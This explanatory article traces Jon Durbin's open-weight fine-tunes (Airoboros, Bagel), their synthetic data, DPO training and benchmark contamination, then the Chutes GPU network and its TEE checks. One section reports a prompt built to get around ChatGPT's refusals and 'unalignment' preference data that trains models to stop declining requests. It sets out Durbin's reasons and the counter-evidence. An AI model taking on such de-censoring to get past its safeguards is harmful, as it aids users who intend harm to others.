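# Jon Durbin's career: from the Airoboros models to Rayon Labs and Chutes

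## How did Jon Durbin begin fine-tuning models, and how did Airoboros work?

Jon Durbin is a software developer who has published open-weight language models since 2023, first the Airoboros models and later the Bagel models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers set during training, and run the model. Durbin later moved to Chutes, a computing service on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants for AI-related work. The TAO Daily's *Excerpts from Subnet 64’s Chutes & Answers AMA* describes him as a backend developer there.

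The public record of Durbin's early work consists mostly of code on GitHub, models and datasets on Hugging Face (the main site for sharing them) and posts on X. Interviews, such as the one in Ige A's *Bittensor’s Biggest Subnet Speaks Out* (2026), come later and concern Chutes. No laboratory backed Airoboros. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how openly developers release their models, describes the maker as "Individual" in its *Airoboros* entry.

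### Base models, fine-tuning and LoRA adapters

Companies first train a language model on a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text well but follows instructions poorly. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on chosen examples, usually pairs of an instruction and a good response. People can write these examples, but that is slow and expensive. Examples written by another language model are called synthetic data.

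Full fine-tuning changes every weight, while a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter leaves each weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. The adapted layer then uses W + BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8, where B has eight columns and A has eight rows, adjusts 65,536. Training fewer numbers doesn't necessarily reduce quality. *GeLoRA* (Ed-dib, Datbayev and Aboussalah, 2024) compared methods on a small model using a set of language-understanding tests. Full fine-tuning changed 184 million weights and averaged 84.2, while LoRA at rank 1 changed about 80,000 and averaged 87.0.

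Individuals still needed a capable base model. In February 2023, Meta released one, LLaMA, to researchers in sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights (7B to 65B). Students at Berkeley soon used LLaMA and conversations from the site ShareGPT to build the chat model Vicuna, according to SuperDataScience's *Vicuña, Gorilla, Chatbot Arena and Socially Beneficial LLMs* (2023). Because Meta had already paid for the expensive part of the training, one person with rented processors and a good set of examples could do the rest.

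### From Self-Instruct to Airoboros

Durbin began by building Airoboros, which was at first a tool for writing training data. He introduced it as "my take on implementing the Self-Instruct paper", a method that Yizhong Wang and colleagues had published in December 2022. Self-Instruct starts with a small set of tasks written by humans. According to SourcePulse's *self-instruct* page, the program prompts a language model such as GPT-3 to write new instructions, with matching inputs and outputs, and then filters the results. It repeats this cycle until the small set has grown into a large dataset.

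An early version of the package, 0.0.4, still needed seeds. According to the description in PyPI's *AIroboros*, on the public index of Python software, Durbin took them from Dolly, a project of the data company Databricks. By version 0.1.0 the seeds had gone. The help text in PyPI's *airoboros* page for that version carries the date 10 May 2023, and its options show how the new procedure ran:

1. The program requests a list of random topics from an OpenAI model. A user can supply a list instead, or narrow the request. Durbin's example asks ten times for 100 significant historical battles, which may yield fewer than 1,000 topics because the lists can overlap.
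2. It then requests batches of instructions related to those topics. A set share of them come with a passage to work on, such as an article to summarise. Durbin worded the prompts so that the passage would hold all the necessary information and not just a link to it.
3. A pattern match removes unusable instructions. The program turns each remaining one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and searches a database of the earlier embeddings. It drops any instruction that lies too close to one already there.
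4. The OpenAI model writes responses to the instructions that survive.

Airoboros used random topics instead of seeds to keep the model from repeating the same few requests. It also used similarity search in place of a word-overlap score (ROUGE), which Durbin considered much slower. The tool ran several requests at once, and Durbin reported that it produced more than 150 unique instructions a minute, though the rate fell as duplicates became more common. At 150 a minute, 100,000 instructions would take about eleven hours. The tool also worked with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which cost a tenth as much as the older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

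A random topic changes the subject of an instruction but does little to change the kind of task, so over the summer Durbin split the generator into separate "instructors". Each had its own prompts for one kind of work: coding, role play, creative writing, songs, step-by-step reasoning, planning, or calling outside functions. Every example kept a label showing which instructor had produced it, and these labels later made a second project possible.

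### The first models

The first 7B model came two days after the help text, on 12 May, according to Featherless' *airoboros-gpt-3.5-turbo-100k-7b* (2023), a page from a company that hosts open models. Durbin made it by fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on 100,000 pairs from GPT-3.5-Turbo.

More is known about the first 13B model because TheBloke, another Hugging Face user, copied Durbin's full model card, the page on which a developer documents a model. It appears in *Airoboros 13B GPTQ 4bit*, TheBloke's release of the model compressed to run on smaller machines. Durbin trained the model on eight Nvidia A100 processors for about 40 hours, going through the data three times. The data came from a prompt designed to get around ChatGPT's refusals, an early attempt at something Bagel took further. The first result was poor at mathematics, coding and answering questions from a given text, where it made up a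 good deal. Durbin wrote more synthetic examples to address those weaknesses and ran one more round of fine-tuning.

Durbin tested the model by having GPT-4 write 200 prompts and grade six models' answers from 0 to 100. Airoboros 13B scored 17,947 points in total and GPT-3.5 scored 18,297, so Durbin reported that Airoboros reached 98.1% of GPT-3.5's score. Vicuna 13B reached 89.1%, and gpt4-x-alpasta, a 30B model, reached 85.3%.

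These figures date from 2023, and even then they called for caution. OpenAI's models supplied the training data, the questions and the grades, so the test could reward answers for resembling OpenAI's style as well as for being correct. Most grades also fall between 80 and 100, where a few points mean little. Airoboros's total was within two percent of GPT-3.5's, but their grades on individual prompts sometimes differed widely. GPT-4 gave Airoboros 20 and GPT-3.5 95 on one prompt, then gave Airoboros 100 and GPT-3.5 0 on another. The total still suggests that a single developer could get a 13B model to produce answers that looked much like ChatGPT's on ordinary requests.

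### Context-obedient question answering

Durbin next worked on the models' tendency to invent answers. In the model card for *airoboros-13b-gpt4-1.1*, Durbin called context-obedient question answering "the most important bit, to me". The aim was for the model to answer from the text it was given, even where that text contradicted what it had learned in training.

The method uses a fixed layout in which plain capitalised markers show where each source begins and ends. Within each source, a second pair of markers encloses details such as a date and a web address, and the passage follows. After all the sources, another pair encloses the questions. Durbin arrived at this layout by trial and error. He admitted that it was "a bit verbose and annoying", but kept it because the model then connected answers to the right sources more reliably.

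The card's example is a short, false news item dated 1 January 2021, with an invented web address. It reads: "blueberries are now green, but will be sticking with the same name." The user asks what colour blueberries are and what the source is. The model replies that they are now green and gives the date and web address.

The example is useful because the passage's claim about blueberries is false. If the passage had called them blue, a correct answer could have come from either the passage or the model's training, and nobody could tell which. A longer example uses an encyclopedia article on Michigan with the names changed, and the model follows the article in giving the capital as Chaslany. In another, one source is a bug report and the other is a note from a programmer who fixed the bug. When asked whether the bug was fixed, the model combines the two sources and cites the note.

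This skill is useful for anyone who wants a model to answer from company documents, but a model trained this way will repeat an error in a document as readily as a fact. Durbin also passed on a user's discovery that when source texts contained questions and answers, the model could keep generating past the user's own question. He recommended replacing the question marks with full stops. For passages irrelevant to the question, he suggested adding an instruction not to make up answers. The card's worked examples show that the behaviour occurs, but the card gives no error rate.

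### Releases and licences

New versions of the data came within days of each other. Version 1.1, with about 1,000 more coding instructions, appeared on 9 June, according to Featherless' *airoboros-13b-gpt4-1.1* (2023). Durbin uploaded *airoboros-13b-gpt4-1.2* (2023) on 15 June and had *airoboros-65b-gpt4-1.3* (2023) online by 20 June. Version 1.3 added thousands of examples that put the reasoning before the answer. Durbin headed the Hugging Face card for the 7B model of version 1.3 with "This version has problems, use if you dare, or wait for 1.4."

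Version 1.4 added jokes, riddles, more role play and programming examples in ten languages. According to a note on Hugging Face (2023), Durbin replaced the 13B model on 25 June with a copy from slightly earlier in training that seemed "a little less overfit", meaning less tied to the exact wording of its examples. He released four versions of the data in about two weeks, making corrections publicly after release.

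In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, and Durbin moved to it. The 2.1 data, used for *airoboros-l2-70b-2.1*, added long role-play conversations built around character descriptions, according to Featherless' *airoboros l2 70b 2.1*. In October Durbin trained Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, on the 3.0 data, using a full fine-tune on six rented A100s, per the script on GitHub. The 3.1 data included more structured tasks, such as extracting information from logs, removing personal details from text, and writing formulas in a machine-readable format, according to Featherless' *airoboros-l2-70b-3.1.2* (2023).

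| Date | Model | Base model | Data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2023 | airoboros-gpt-3.5-turbo-100k-7b | LLaMA 7B | 100,000 GPT-3.5 pairs | CC BY-NC 4.0 (non-commercial) |
| 2023, card undated | airoboros-13b | LLaMA 13B | First 13B set | LLaMA licence; OpenAI terms for the data |
| 9 June 2023 | airoboros-13b-gpt4-1.1 | LLaMA 13B | 1.1 | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
| 15 June 2023 | airoboros-13b-gpt4-1.2 | LLaMA 13B | 1.2 | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
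| By 20 June 2023 | airoboros-65b-gpt4-1.3 | LLaMA 65B | 1.3 | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
| 25 June 2023 (re-upload) | airoboros-13b-gpt4-1.4 | LLaMA 13B | 1.4 | Research use only |
| Summer 2023 | airoboros-l2-7b and l2-13b | Llama 2 | 2.0 and m2.0 | Research use only |
| 2023 | airoboros-l2-70b-2.1 | Llama 2 70B | 2.1 | Llama 2 licence |
| 21 October 2023 | airoboros-l2-70b-3.1.2 | Llama 2 70B | 3.1 | Llama 2 licence |
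| May 2024 | airoboros-dpo-110b-3.3 | Qwen1.5-110B | 3.2, with many outside datasets | Qwen licence tag; own terms "purposely left ambiguous" |

The last column reflects a licensing problem that Durbin never fully settled. In the 1.1 card, he gave two reasons for ruling out commercial use. Meta had licensed LLaMA for research only, and OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' output to build competing models, which arguably include fine-tuned assistants. Meta eased the first restriction with Llama 2, which it allowed most businesses to use. The second restriction applied to the training data, so it remained regardless of the base model. That summer, Durbin still marked every dataset as "subject to OpenAI license" in the PyPI description of *airoboros*.

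From the 2.1 model for Llama 2 70B onwards, the licence tags in the table are those of the base models. Durbin built the 110B model on a base from the Chinese company Alibaba and also trained it with DPO (direct preference optimization), which uses pairs of a better and a worse answer. Its licence tag on Hugging Face is Alibaba's. The European Open Source AI Index lists the weights' licence as deliberately ambiguous, the code as open under Apache 2.0, and the data as research-only. A company that wanted to sell a product based on the model had to judge the risk itself. According to the index, Durbin documented the training less fully after version 3.1.2.

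### The project's goals and LMoE

Durbin explained the reasons for this approach in the README, the introductory text, for version 2.2.2 of the *airoboros* code. Durbin argued that a model can be only as good as its data, and that because good data is hard to assemble by hand, language models should do as much of the work as possible. Durbin also wrote that large commercial models were too expensive for individuals and small firms to build or run, and were "subject to RLHF bias, censorship, and changes without notice". RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. In Durbin's view, a smaller model with excellent data for one task could come close to a large one at that task, and many people could each build one such model.

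Airoboros addressed one part of this complaint better than the rest, because nobody else can alter a model stored on a user's own disk. But if GPT-4 writes the training examples, the smaller model can pick up GPT-4's slant and refusals. Durbin knew of this dependence and listed removing it as work in progress, so that the datasets could become "completely free and open source".

In August 2023, Durbin released LMoE, a "LoRA mixture of experts", as a way to combine the specialists. In *airoboros LMoE*, Willison noted the strong rumour at the time that GPT-4 consisted of several specialised models, and called LMoE the first open-source version of that pattern Willison had seen. LMoE only loosely resembles a standard mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token, or fragment of text, to a few of many small sub-networks inside one large network, whereas LMoE makes one choice for the whole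 request.

It relies on the labels that the instructors left on the data. One script sorts the examples by label, and another trains a LoRA adapter for each group, such as coding or role play. Each group also includes a sample from the others, in case a request goes to the wrong adapter. When a user sends a request, the server turns it into an embedding and searches for the most similar training examples, considering 25 neighbours in Durbin's sample command. It then loads the best-matching adapter onto a single Llama 2 base model. Alternatively, the server can ask the model to choose from a list of adapters with descriptions, or the user can name one directly.

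Durbin thought a trained classifier would probably route requests best, but it would need retraining for every new adapter. With a similarity search, anyone could contribute an adapter and its training data, and the server could use the adapter immediately. Durbin imagined hundreds or thousands of adapters on one base model, and perhaps a hosted service with an exchange for private and paid adapters.

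Testing whether the idea beats ordinary fine-tuning requires comparing a set of adapters, split by task, with a single model of the same size trained on all the data. Splitting lets each adapter specialise, but each one misses most of the examples, and a routing mistake can send a request to the wrong adapter. The README for version 2.2.2 lists this comparison as still "in progress", and the page for the largest set of adapters, *airoboros-lmoe-70b-2.1*, links to the code but gives no scores. Durbin had shown that the mechanism runs, but not yet that it improves the answers.

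### The a16z grant and later uses

In the same README, Durbin thanks the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) for "sponsoring the costs associated with building models and associated tools". The firm had announced a grant programme on 30 August 2023, and it took no equity in return for the money. Bornstein and Radovanovic (2023) explained in *Supporting the Open Source AI Community* that even fine-tuning takes considerable computing power and that developers often could not afford to continue.

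Clark (2023), in *Import AI 339*, listed the eight grants in the first batch by project. One was for "instruction-tuning LLMs on synthetic data", which is what Airoboros did. Durbin's thanks establish that he was sponsored, but his place among the first eight is inferred from that description. The timing fits, since the thanks are absent from the package description of earlier that summer and present in version 2.2.2. Clark saw the programme as part of a wider dispute over whether AI is safer under central control or in many hands.

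TheBloke released compressed copies of the models that could run on home computers, and the hosting company DeepInfra offered version 2.2.1 of the 70B model as a service, according to DeepInfra's *airoboros 70b*. Researchers also used Durbin's data. In December 2024, Ed-dib and colleagues used his airoboros-gpt4-1.4.1-mpt dataset to test GeLoRA, their method for choosing the rank of a LoRA adapter layer by layer, on instruction following. GeLoRA estimates how many independent directions the data occupies before and after each layer, and gives a higher rank to layers where that number grows. They fine-tuned Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, on the dataset and graded it with MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions. The experiment compared training methods and did not examine the quality of Durbin's examples, which he had generated about eighteen months earlier.

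## What did Bagel add, and why did Durbin train models to refuse less?

OpenAI's models had written most of the Airoboros data. For Bagel, Durbin combined that data with dozens of public datasets and added a second training stage, which used DPO on preference pairs. He created the code repository on 2 December 2023 and last updated it on 11 April 2024. In its README, *A bagel, with everything* (2023), Durbin says he took the name from the film *Everything Everywhere All at Once*.

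### Combining the datasets

The first stage is ordinary fine-tuning on instructions and responses, as with Airoboros. Durbin used 21 sources for the first version, and the final README lists 34. They cover reading comprehension, mathematics, Python, database queries, role play and offensive cybersecurity. Durbin also added movie scripts and old books to make the model less boring.

Public datasets reuse data from one another, so the same instruction can appear several times with different answers. Durbin gave each dataset a confidence score and loaded the highest-scoring ones first. The code computes an identifier from the text of each instruction and skips any identifier it already holds, so it keeps only the copy from the most trusted dataset. This removes only exact repeats, since changing even a comma produces a new identifier. About 1.6 million instructions and 59,000 preference pairs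 remained for the first version, according to Durbin's card for *bagel-dpo-7b-v0.1*.

Durbin then wrote each instruction in four chat formats. A chat format is a layout that marks which text comes from the user and where the model's answer should begin, and in 2023 each family of models had its own. He hoped that using all four formats for every instruction, rather than one chosen at random, would help the model generalise.

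Because of this repetition, one pass through the data covered each instruction four times, so Durbin advised a single pass at most. Durbin ran out of budget while training the first 7B model and stopped about halfway, after roughly two passes through each instruction. Later versions included an instruction in each format with a probability of 0.75, so it appeared three times per pass on average. Durbin noted on the card for *bagel-7b-v0.4* that by then Massed Compute, a GPU rental company, was donating processors for some of the models.

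The main releases were:

- **December 2023 (inferred from the version number):** bagel-7b-v0.1 and its DPO version, on Mistral 7B.
- **31 December 2023:** *bagel-34b-v0.2* (2023), on Yi-34B-200K from the Chinese company 01.AI, before DPO. The same day Durbin released *nontoxic-bagel-34b-v0.2* (2023), with part of the DPO data.
- **1 January 2024:** *bagel-dpo-34b-v0.2* (2024), with the full DPO data.
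- **5 January 2024:** *bagel-8x7b-v0.2*, on Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model.
- **Undated:** bagel-7b-v0.4 on Mistral 7B, a 20B model on InternLM2, and *bagel-dpo-34b-v0.5* on an updated Yi.

### How DPO works

RLHF is the older way to train on preferences. A developer first trains a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then uses reinforcement learning to make the language model give answers that score highly. This requires running several models at once and continually generating new answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to reach the same goal without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The simpler method would appeal to a developer like Durbin, who had stopped a training run halfway to save money.

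Their derivation starts from the RLHF objective: maximise the reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from a fixed starting model. A number called β sets the size of the penalty. The ideal model under this objective takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(reward/β), and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

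reward = β × log(trained model's probability ÷ starting model's probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

When two answers respond to the same prompt, the last term is identical for both and cancels. The loss for one pair is then

loss = −log σ(β [chosen log-ratio − rejected log-ratio]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. Each log-ratio is the natural logarithm in the first formula: how much more or less likely the answer has become since training began.

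At the start the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is 0.693. After some training, the chosen answer might have a log-ratio of +2, making it about 7.4 times as likely as before, and the rejected answer −3, making it about a twentieth as likely. With β = 0.1, the margin is then 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, σ(0.5) is about 0.622, and the loss is about 0.474. The pair now changes the weights less than it did at the start, because the size of each update depends on how badly the model still ranks the two answers. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make a model degenerate.

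With β = 0.5, the same log-ratios would give a margin of 2.5 and a loss of only 0.079. A larger β therefore leaves little loss to remove by moving the model further from where it started.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 also give a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.474, but the preferred answer has become *less* likely than before. The makers of Smaug, a later model, ran into this problem.

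### The preference datasets

Durbin took some of the pairs from other people's datasets, including HelpSteer, NVIDIA's set of human-rated answers, and made several sets himself to address particular weaknesses. The truthy set covers common misconceptions. It also trains the model when to speak as an AI system, with no body or location, and when to speak as a human character it is playing. The gutenberg set uses public-domain books to improve novel writing, and the py set covers Python. The contextual set continues the Airoboros work on answering from a supplied text and uses the same layout.

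Durbin built another set from the creative answers in Airoboros. GPT-4 had rewritten them to be longer and less clichéd, so he used each rewritten version as the preferred answer and the earlier one as the rejected answer.

Even so, Durbin did not recommend the DPO models for everything. According to the description on the *Bagel 34B v0.2* (2024) page of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, the DPO version does better on benchmarks, but the earlier version is "likely better for creative writing, roleplay, etc." Durbin made the same recommendation about role play for the 7B model of version 0.4, by which time the mix included the gutenberg pairs. These recommendations were Durbin's judgement, and he gave no measurements of creative writing to support them. One plausible explanation is that preference training narrows the range of answers a model gives, which helps on a test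 with one right answer but hurts in fiction.

### Benchmark names in the training data

Several of Bagel's sources share their names with the benchmarks that developers use to compare models. If test questions leak into training, which researchers call contamination, a model can score well by remembering the answers. On the first DPO card, Durbin conceded that "you will see benchmark names in the list" and explained that Bagel used only the train splits, the portions of a dataset set aside for training. Readers evidently raised the issue, because by version 0.5 the note was sharper: "If you don't know the difference between train and test, please learn."

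Durbin also ran a similarity check at the end, using embeddings to find training items that were too close to questions from common benchmarks. He doesn't give the cut-off in the cards, so an outsider can't tell how close a paraphrase could come before the check removed it. He used train splits "if a split was provided", but doesn't explain what he did with datasets that had none.

Durbin's comparison of Bagel with OpenHermes 2.5, another fine-tune of Mistral 7B, allows a partial test of the worry. It covers nine benchmarks, six of which are named among Bagel's sources.

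| Benchmark | Named among Bagel's sources? | Bagel (%) | OpenHermes 2.5 (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Yes | 67.15 | 64.76 | +2.39 |
| BoolQ | Yes | 88.13 | 88.35 | −0.22 |
| MMLU | Yes | 64.08 | 63.47 | +0.61 |
| OpenBookQA | Yes | 51.00 | 49.80 | +1.20 |
| PIQA | Yes | 84.06 | 84.00 | +0.06 |
| WinoGrande | Yes | 75.61 | 74.43 | +1.18 |
| GSM8K | No | 56.18 | 48.52 | +7.66 |
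| HellaSwag | No | 83.97 | 84.14 | −0.17 |
| TruthfulQA | No | 62.75 | 52.95 | +9.80 |

Bagel's large leads are on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. These leads more likely came from Durbin training for these kinds of question than from memorised test answers. Bagel's data included a good deal of mathematics, and the truthy pairs dealt with misconceptions directly. Its average lead on the six named datasets is under one point, whereas memorising their test answers should have put it well ahead on them.

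Train-split questions are legitimate training material, but a model trained on them learns the style and typical content of the matching test, which limits what the scores can show. A model trained on thousands of WinoGrande puzzles has an advantage on WinoGrande that may not carry over to a user's own problem. The scores are decent evidence that Bagel handled familiar question types about as well as its rivals or better, but weak evidence of how it handled unfamiliar ones. Durbin later removed MMLU and a reading test called DROP from the training sources.

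### Training models to refuse less

Commercial assistants decline some requests because their makers train them to. Durbin's first Airoboros models, from May 2023, were partly an experiment in not passing on those refusals. He reported that the experiment worked, but in the cards for both the 7B model and *airoboros-13b* (2023), which followed on 19 May, he warned against using the models because their answers weren't very good and the data might contain harmful material.

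Durbin returned to the idea later that year with version 2.2 of the Airoboros data, which included examples meant to loosen the model's restrictions, though the model kept some restraint by default. On the card for the follow-up, *airoboros-l2-70b-2.2.1*, Durbin listed "(less aggressive) de-censoring" among the changes. For Bagel, Durbin used a set of preference pairs that taught models to answer requests they would otherwise have declined. The set came out under unalignment, a shared Hugging Face account whose members include Durbin and another developer, Eric Hartford. Durbin labelled the set "highly toxic and potentially illegal content" and said it was meant only for academic and lawful purposes.

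This training did not remove refusals completely. Durbin advised users who got too many refusals from the first DPO model to try the version without DPO. The other preference datasets may have reintroduced some caution, since they trained the model towards answers that raters and commercial models favoured.

Durbin set out the reasons alongside the Airoboros 2.2 models:

- Laws differ between places and change over time, so a single set of refusals can't match them all.
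- A model may react to a word and miss the meaning. Durbin's example was a model that treats "stealing eggs from a chicken" as a crime.
- The model only produces text, and what happens next is the user's responsibility.
- Many people work with sensitive material. A court stenographer whose equipment filtered out illegal content would find it useless.

In accompanying disclaimers, Durbin wrote that the models' output did not necessarily reflect Durbin's beliefs, urged extreme caution in countries with less freedom of speech, and required users to accept all liability.

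The main objection is that the same training helps people who intend harm, and that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) gathered 8,608 repositories of open models modified to weaken their safety training, and tested 20 representative ones on unsafe requests, such as requests for election disinformation or instructions for crimes. Unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average, and modified models complied with far more. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) examines the use of such models in cybercrime.

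Sokhansanj's averages describe a class of models, and Durbin published no refusal rate for Bagel itself. Complying with a request also doesn't necessarily cause harm, because some of what a model tells a user is already easy to find. But Sokhansanj confirmed that this kind of modification generally does what its makers intend, and it does so for every user.

Durbin's four reasons, written two years before that study, answer the objection only in part. The egg example is a persuasive case against clumsy refusals, but a developer could fix those by teaching a model to tell harmless requests from harmful ones. Unlike a stenographer's machine, which records what someone has already said, a language model can supply information that its user lacked. A liability clause protects Durbin but not anyone a user harms. His most practical concession was the nontoxic 34B model, which gave people a more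 restrained choice, though they could still use the other one.

### Reuse and the Smaug model

Other developers soon built on both the models and the data. A group called NLPinas averaged the weights of the nontoxic and full DPO versions to study how the preference data affected censorship. The merged model, *yi-bagel-2x34b* (2024), entered Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard in fourth place on 11 January 2024, ten days after the later of the two versions came out. The developer nbeerbower used the gutenberg pairs to train *llama-3-gutenberg-8B* for creative writing.

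Durbin also reused the reduced-refusal pairs in the 110B Airoboros model, according to the European Open Source AI Index. The documentation of Oumi, a toolkit for training models, lists them with the truthy pairs in a larger mix that another user assembled. Such copies would remain even if Durbin deleted the original set. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) attributes the continued circulation of uncensored models to this kind of redistribution.

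Bagel's best-known descendant is Smaug-34B-v0.1, from Abacus AI. Arka Pal and colleagues started from bagel-34b-v0.2, the version before DPO, and trained it with a modified loss called DPO-Positive. They had found that when two answers differ by only a few characters, as in many mathematics problems, ordinary DPO can make the preferred answer less likely while still widening the gap between it and the rejected one. Their loss prevents this. Smaug averaged 77.29 on the six leaderboard tests, but its training data included preference pairs made from two of them, ARC and HellaSwag, so the earlier caution about familiar question types also applies to this score.

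A user named fblgit disputed Smaug's ancestry in a discussion titled *The model card is wrong base_model*. fblgit compared the raw weights and reported that Smaug was closer to 34Beagles than to bagel-34b-v0.2, but decided after further comparisons that the real parent was the nontoxic Bagel. The makers replied that they had trained from bagel-34b-v0.2 and asked how fblgit's unpublished similarity measure worked. Another participant pointed out that similar training can change two models in similar ways. The makers' account is better supported, and fblgit's final candidate was also one of Durbin's models. Abacus AI built the larger Smaug 72B on Alibaba's Qwen-72B instead, according to NVIDIA's description of the model.

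## What does Durbin do at Rayon Labs and Chutes?

Durbin's last large fine-tune, the 110B Airoboros model, came out in May 2024. Durbin's next public project, Chutes, runs other developers' open-weight models on graphics processors (GPUs) owned by third parties and charges customers for the output. The GPU owners are paid through Bittensor.

### Bittensor, subnets and emissions

Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer who co-founded Bittensor, told Fortune (2024) that the idea for it came from looking at Bitcoin in 2015. Bitcoin gives new coins to people whose computers keep its records, which is called mining. Bittensor applies the same method to AI-related work.

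The network consists of subnets, each a market with its own tasks and rules. Miners do the work, validators score it, and the network rewards both with newly issued tokens, called emissions. Bittensor's main token is TAO. Since an upgrade in early 2025, each subnet has also had its own token, and subnets that attract more TAO from investors receive more emissions.

Chutes is subnet 64, and its miners supply GPUs. According to Tokenomist, a site that tracks token supplies, 50% of the subnet's new tokens go to a pool that lets people trade them, 41% to miners and validators, and 9% to the subnet's owner. Miners can therefore earn money even when customers pay very little, which allowed Chutes to offer its service for free at first.

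### Durbin's role and the tie to Rayon Labs

No public account explains when or how Durbin joined Rayon Labs. Chutes says it was founded in 2024, and the service launched at the end of January 2025, so Durbin probably joined in the second half of 2024.

The code is better evidence of what Durbin does. On PyPI, Durbin has published the Chutes developer kit, the miners' command-line tool, a program that validates graphics cards, another that verifies language models, and the encryption software for customers. The old Airoboros package is there too. The TAO Daily's *Jon Durbin Explains Chutes’ Next Phase as the GPU Market Tightens* describes Durbin as a core contributor and backend developer. Own Your Mind's *Chutes*, a critical analysis from April 2026, names Durbin as the founder but cites no evidence.

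Other people also built important parts. *I built an open-source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute*, a first-person account published by Agar and tagged "vince", covers nine months of work on the privacy system described below.

Rayon Labs is harder to define. Victor.crypto (2025), in *Rayon Labs*, called it a company operating three subnets: Chutes, the fine-tuning service Gradients, and Nineteen, which specialises in fast responses. A correction now on the profile describes Rayon Labs as a decentralised group of developers who contributed to several subnets, and names Chutes Global Corp as the owner of Chutes. Own Your Mind had searched for a company registered under Rayon Labs' name or Durbin's and found none. That is compatible with the correction, because Chutes (2026) identifies the company in its terms of service as Chutes Global Corp., registered in Delaware. Those terms do not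 mention Rayon Labs.

### One request, from container to answer

Chutes designed its system on the assumption that miners are anonymous and may cheat. A miner could run a cheaper model than the customer paid for, claim to own a better GPU, or read the customer's prompts. A request to a language model on a protected machine passes through these steps:

1. **Packaging.** A developer writes a short Python program, called a chute, that names the model, its exact version and the GPUs it needs. Chutes builds this into a container, a package holding everything the program needs to run. It computes hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the files and code, then signs the container.
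2. **Checking the GPU.** Durbin's validation program, GraVal, makes the miner's card perform a series of large matrix multiplications. The time taken and the pattern of memory use reveal the card's speed and memory, so a cheap card can't pass for an expensive one. The program returns only diagonal slices of the matrices, which keeps the amount of data small.
3. **Checking the whole machine.** The validator sends a random number. The processor replies with a signed report that includes that number and measurements of the software that started the machine. The GPU supplies its own signed report. The validator compares the measurements with an approved set, and the machine receives the key to its encrypted disk only if they match.
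4. **Launching the model.** The machine accepts only containers that carry Chutes' signature. The running container sends its hashes to the validator, receives an encryption key, and downloads the specified version of the model. Chutes then usually blocks its outbound network traffic.
5. **Sending the prompt.** The customer's software fetches the machine's public key and uses it to create a 32-byte secret that only that machine can recover. It derives an encryption key from the secret and encrypts the prompt. Chutes' servers forward the encrypted prompt without being able to read it.
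6. **Returning the answer.** The machine decrypts the prompt, runs the model, and encrypts the answer with a key that only the customer's software can reconstruct.

The last two steps describe an optional mode, which Agar explains in detail in *End-to-End Encrypted AI Inference with Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Each request also carries a single-use code that expires after 75 seconds, so nobody can record a request and send it again. The key exchange, ML-KEM-768, is meant to resist future quantum computers, so that an eavesdropper can't store today's traffic and decrypt it years later.

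Chutes keeps checking miners while the model is running, because a miner might load the correct model at launch and swap in a cheaper one afterwards. A service called watchtower can request from a miner, at any time, the hash of a random slice of the model's files. It removes miners who return a wrong answer or none. Another component attaches a hash to each token of output that ties the token to the named model and version.

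### What a TEE hides, and what users must still trust

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, uses hardware to hide a prompt from the person who controls the computer, which ordinary software can't do. On Chutes' protected machines, an Intel processor encrypts the memory of the virtual machine that runs the model, so an operator who inspects that memory sees only scrambled data. Nvidia's hardware protects the data on the GPU and on its way there. In the end-to-end mode, Chutes can't read the prompt either, though it still sees token counts for billing.

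A TEE does not stop the program inside it from misusing users' data. Chutes gives the example of a model server with one added line that logs every prompt. The hardware would still protect that program while it copied the user's data. Users therefore depend on Chutes' checks of the code, and some of the components that do the checking are closed source.

Users can check a machine's signed report themselves, but this step is also optional. A customer who skips it must trust Chutes that the public key belongs to a genuine TEE, because Chutes' servers supply the key. A customer who does check the report still needs to know which measurements to expect. In the spring, Agar wrote that anyone could rebuild the software and compare the results. In July, however, Chutes was still building a tool to let outsiders calculate the measurements "instead of trusting our published values" (Agar, 2026, in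 *Last Week in Chutes*). On 25 August, Khan (2026) reported in *Last Week in Chutes* that the method worked in initial tests and that the team was finishing verification and documentation.

The hardware is a more serious concern, because miners have physical possession of it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes TEE.fail, an attack disclosed in October 2025. Researchers forged an Intel attestation report with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed at Intel's highest trust level. The work took about 15 minutes. The researchers behind an earlier attack of the same kind advised networks not to let just anyone join as a trusted machine, but Chutes' design lets anonymous miners join.

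The named targets were other networks, so this does not prove that anyone has broken into Chutes. But a miner who could forge the report in step 3 might obtain the disk key outside a real TEE, and many of the later software checks would then run on a machine the miner controlled. Chutes states in its terms that it does not promise that any TEE is "impervious to compromise", which is more accurate than the claim in its security documentation that reading the memory is physically impossible.

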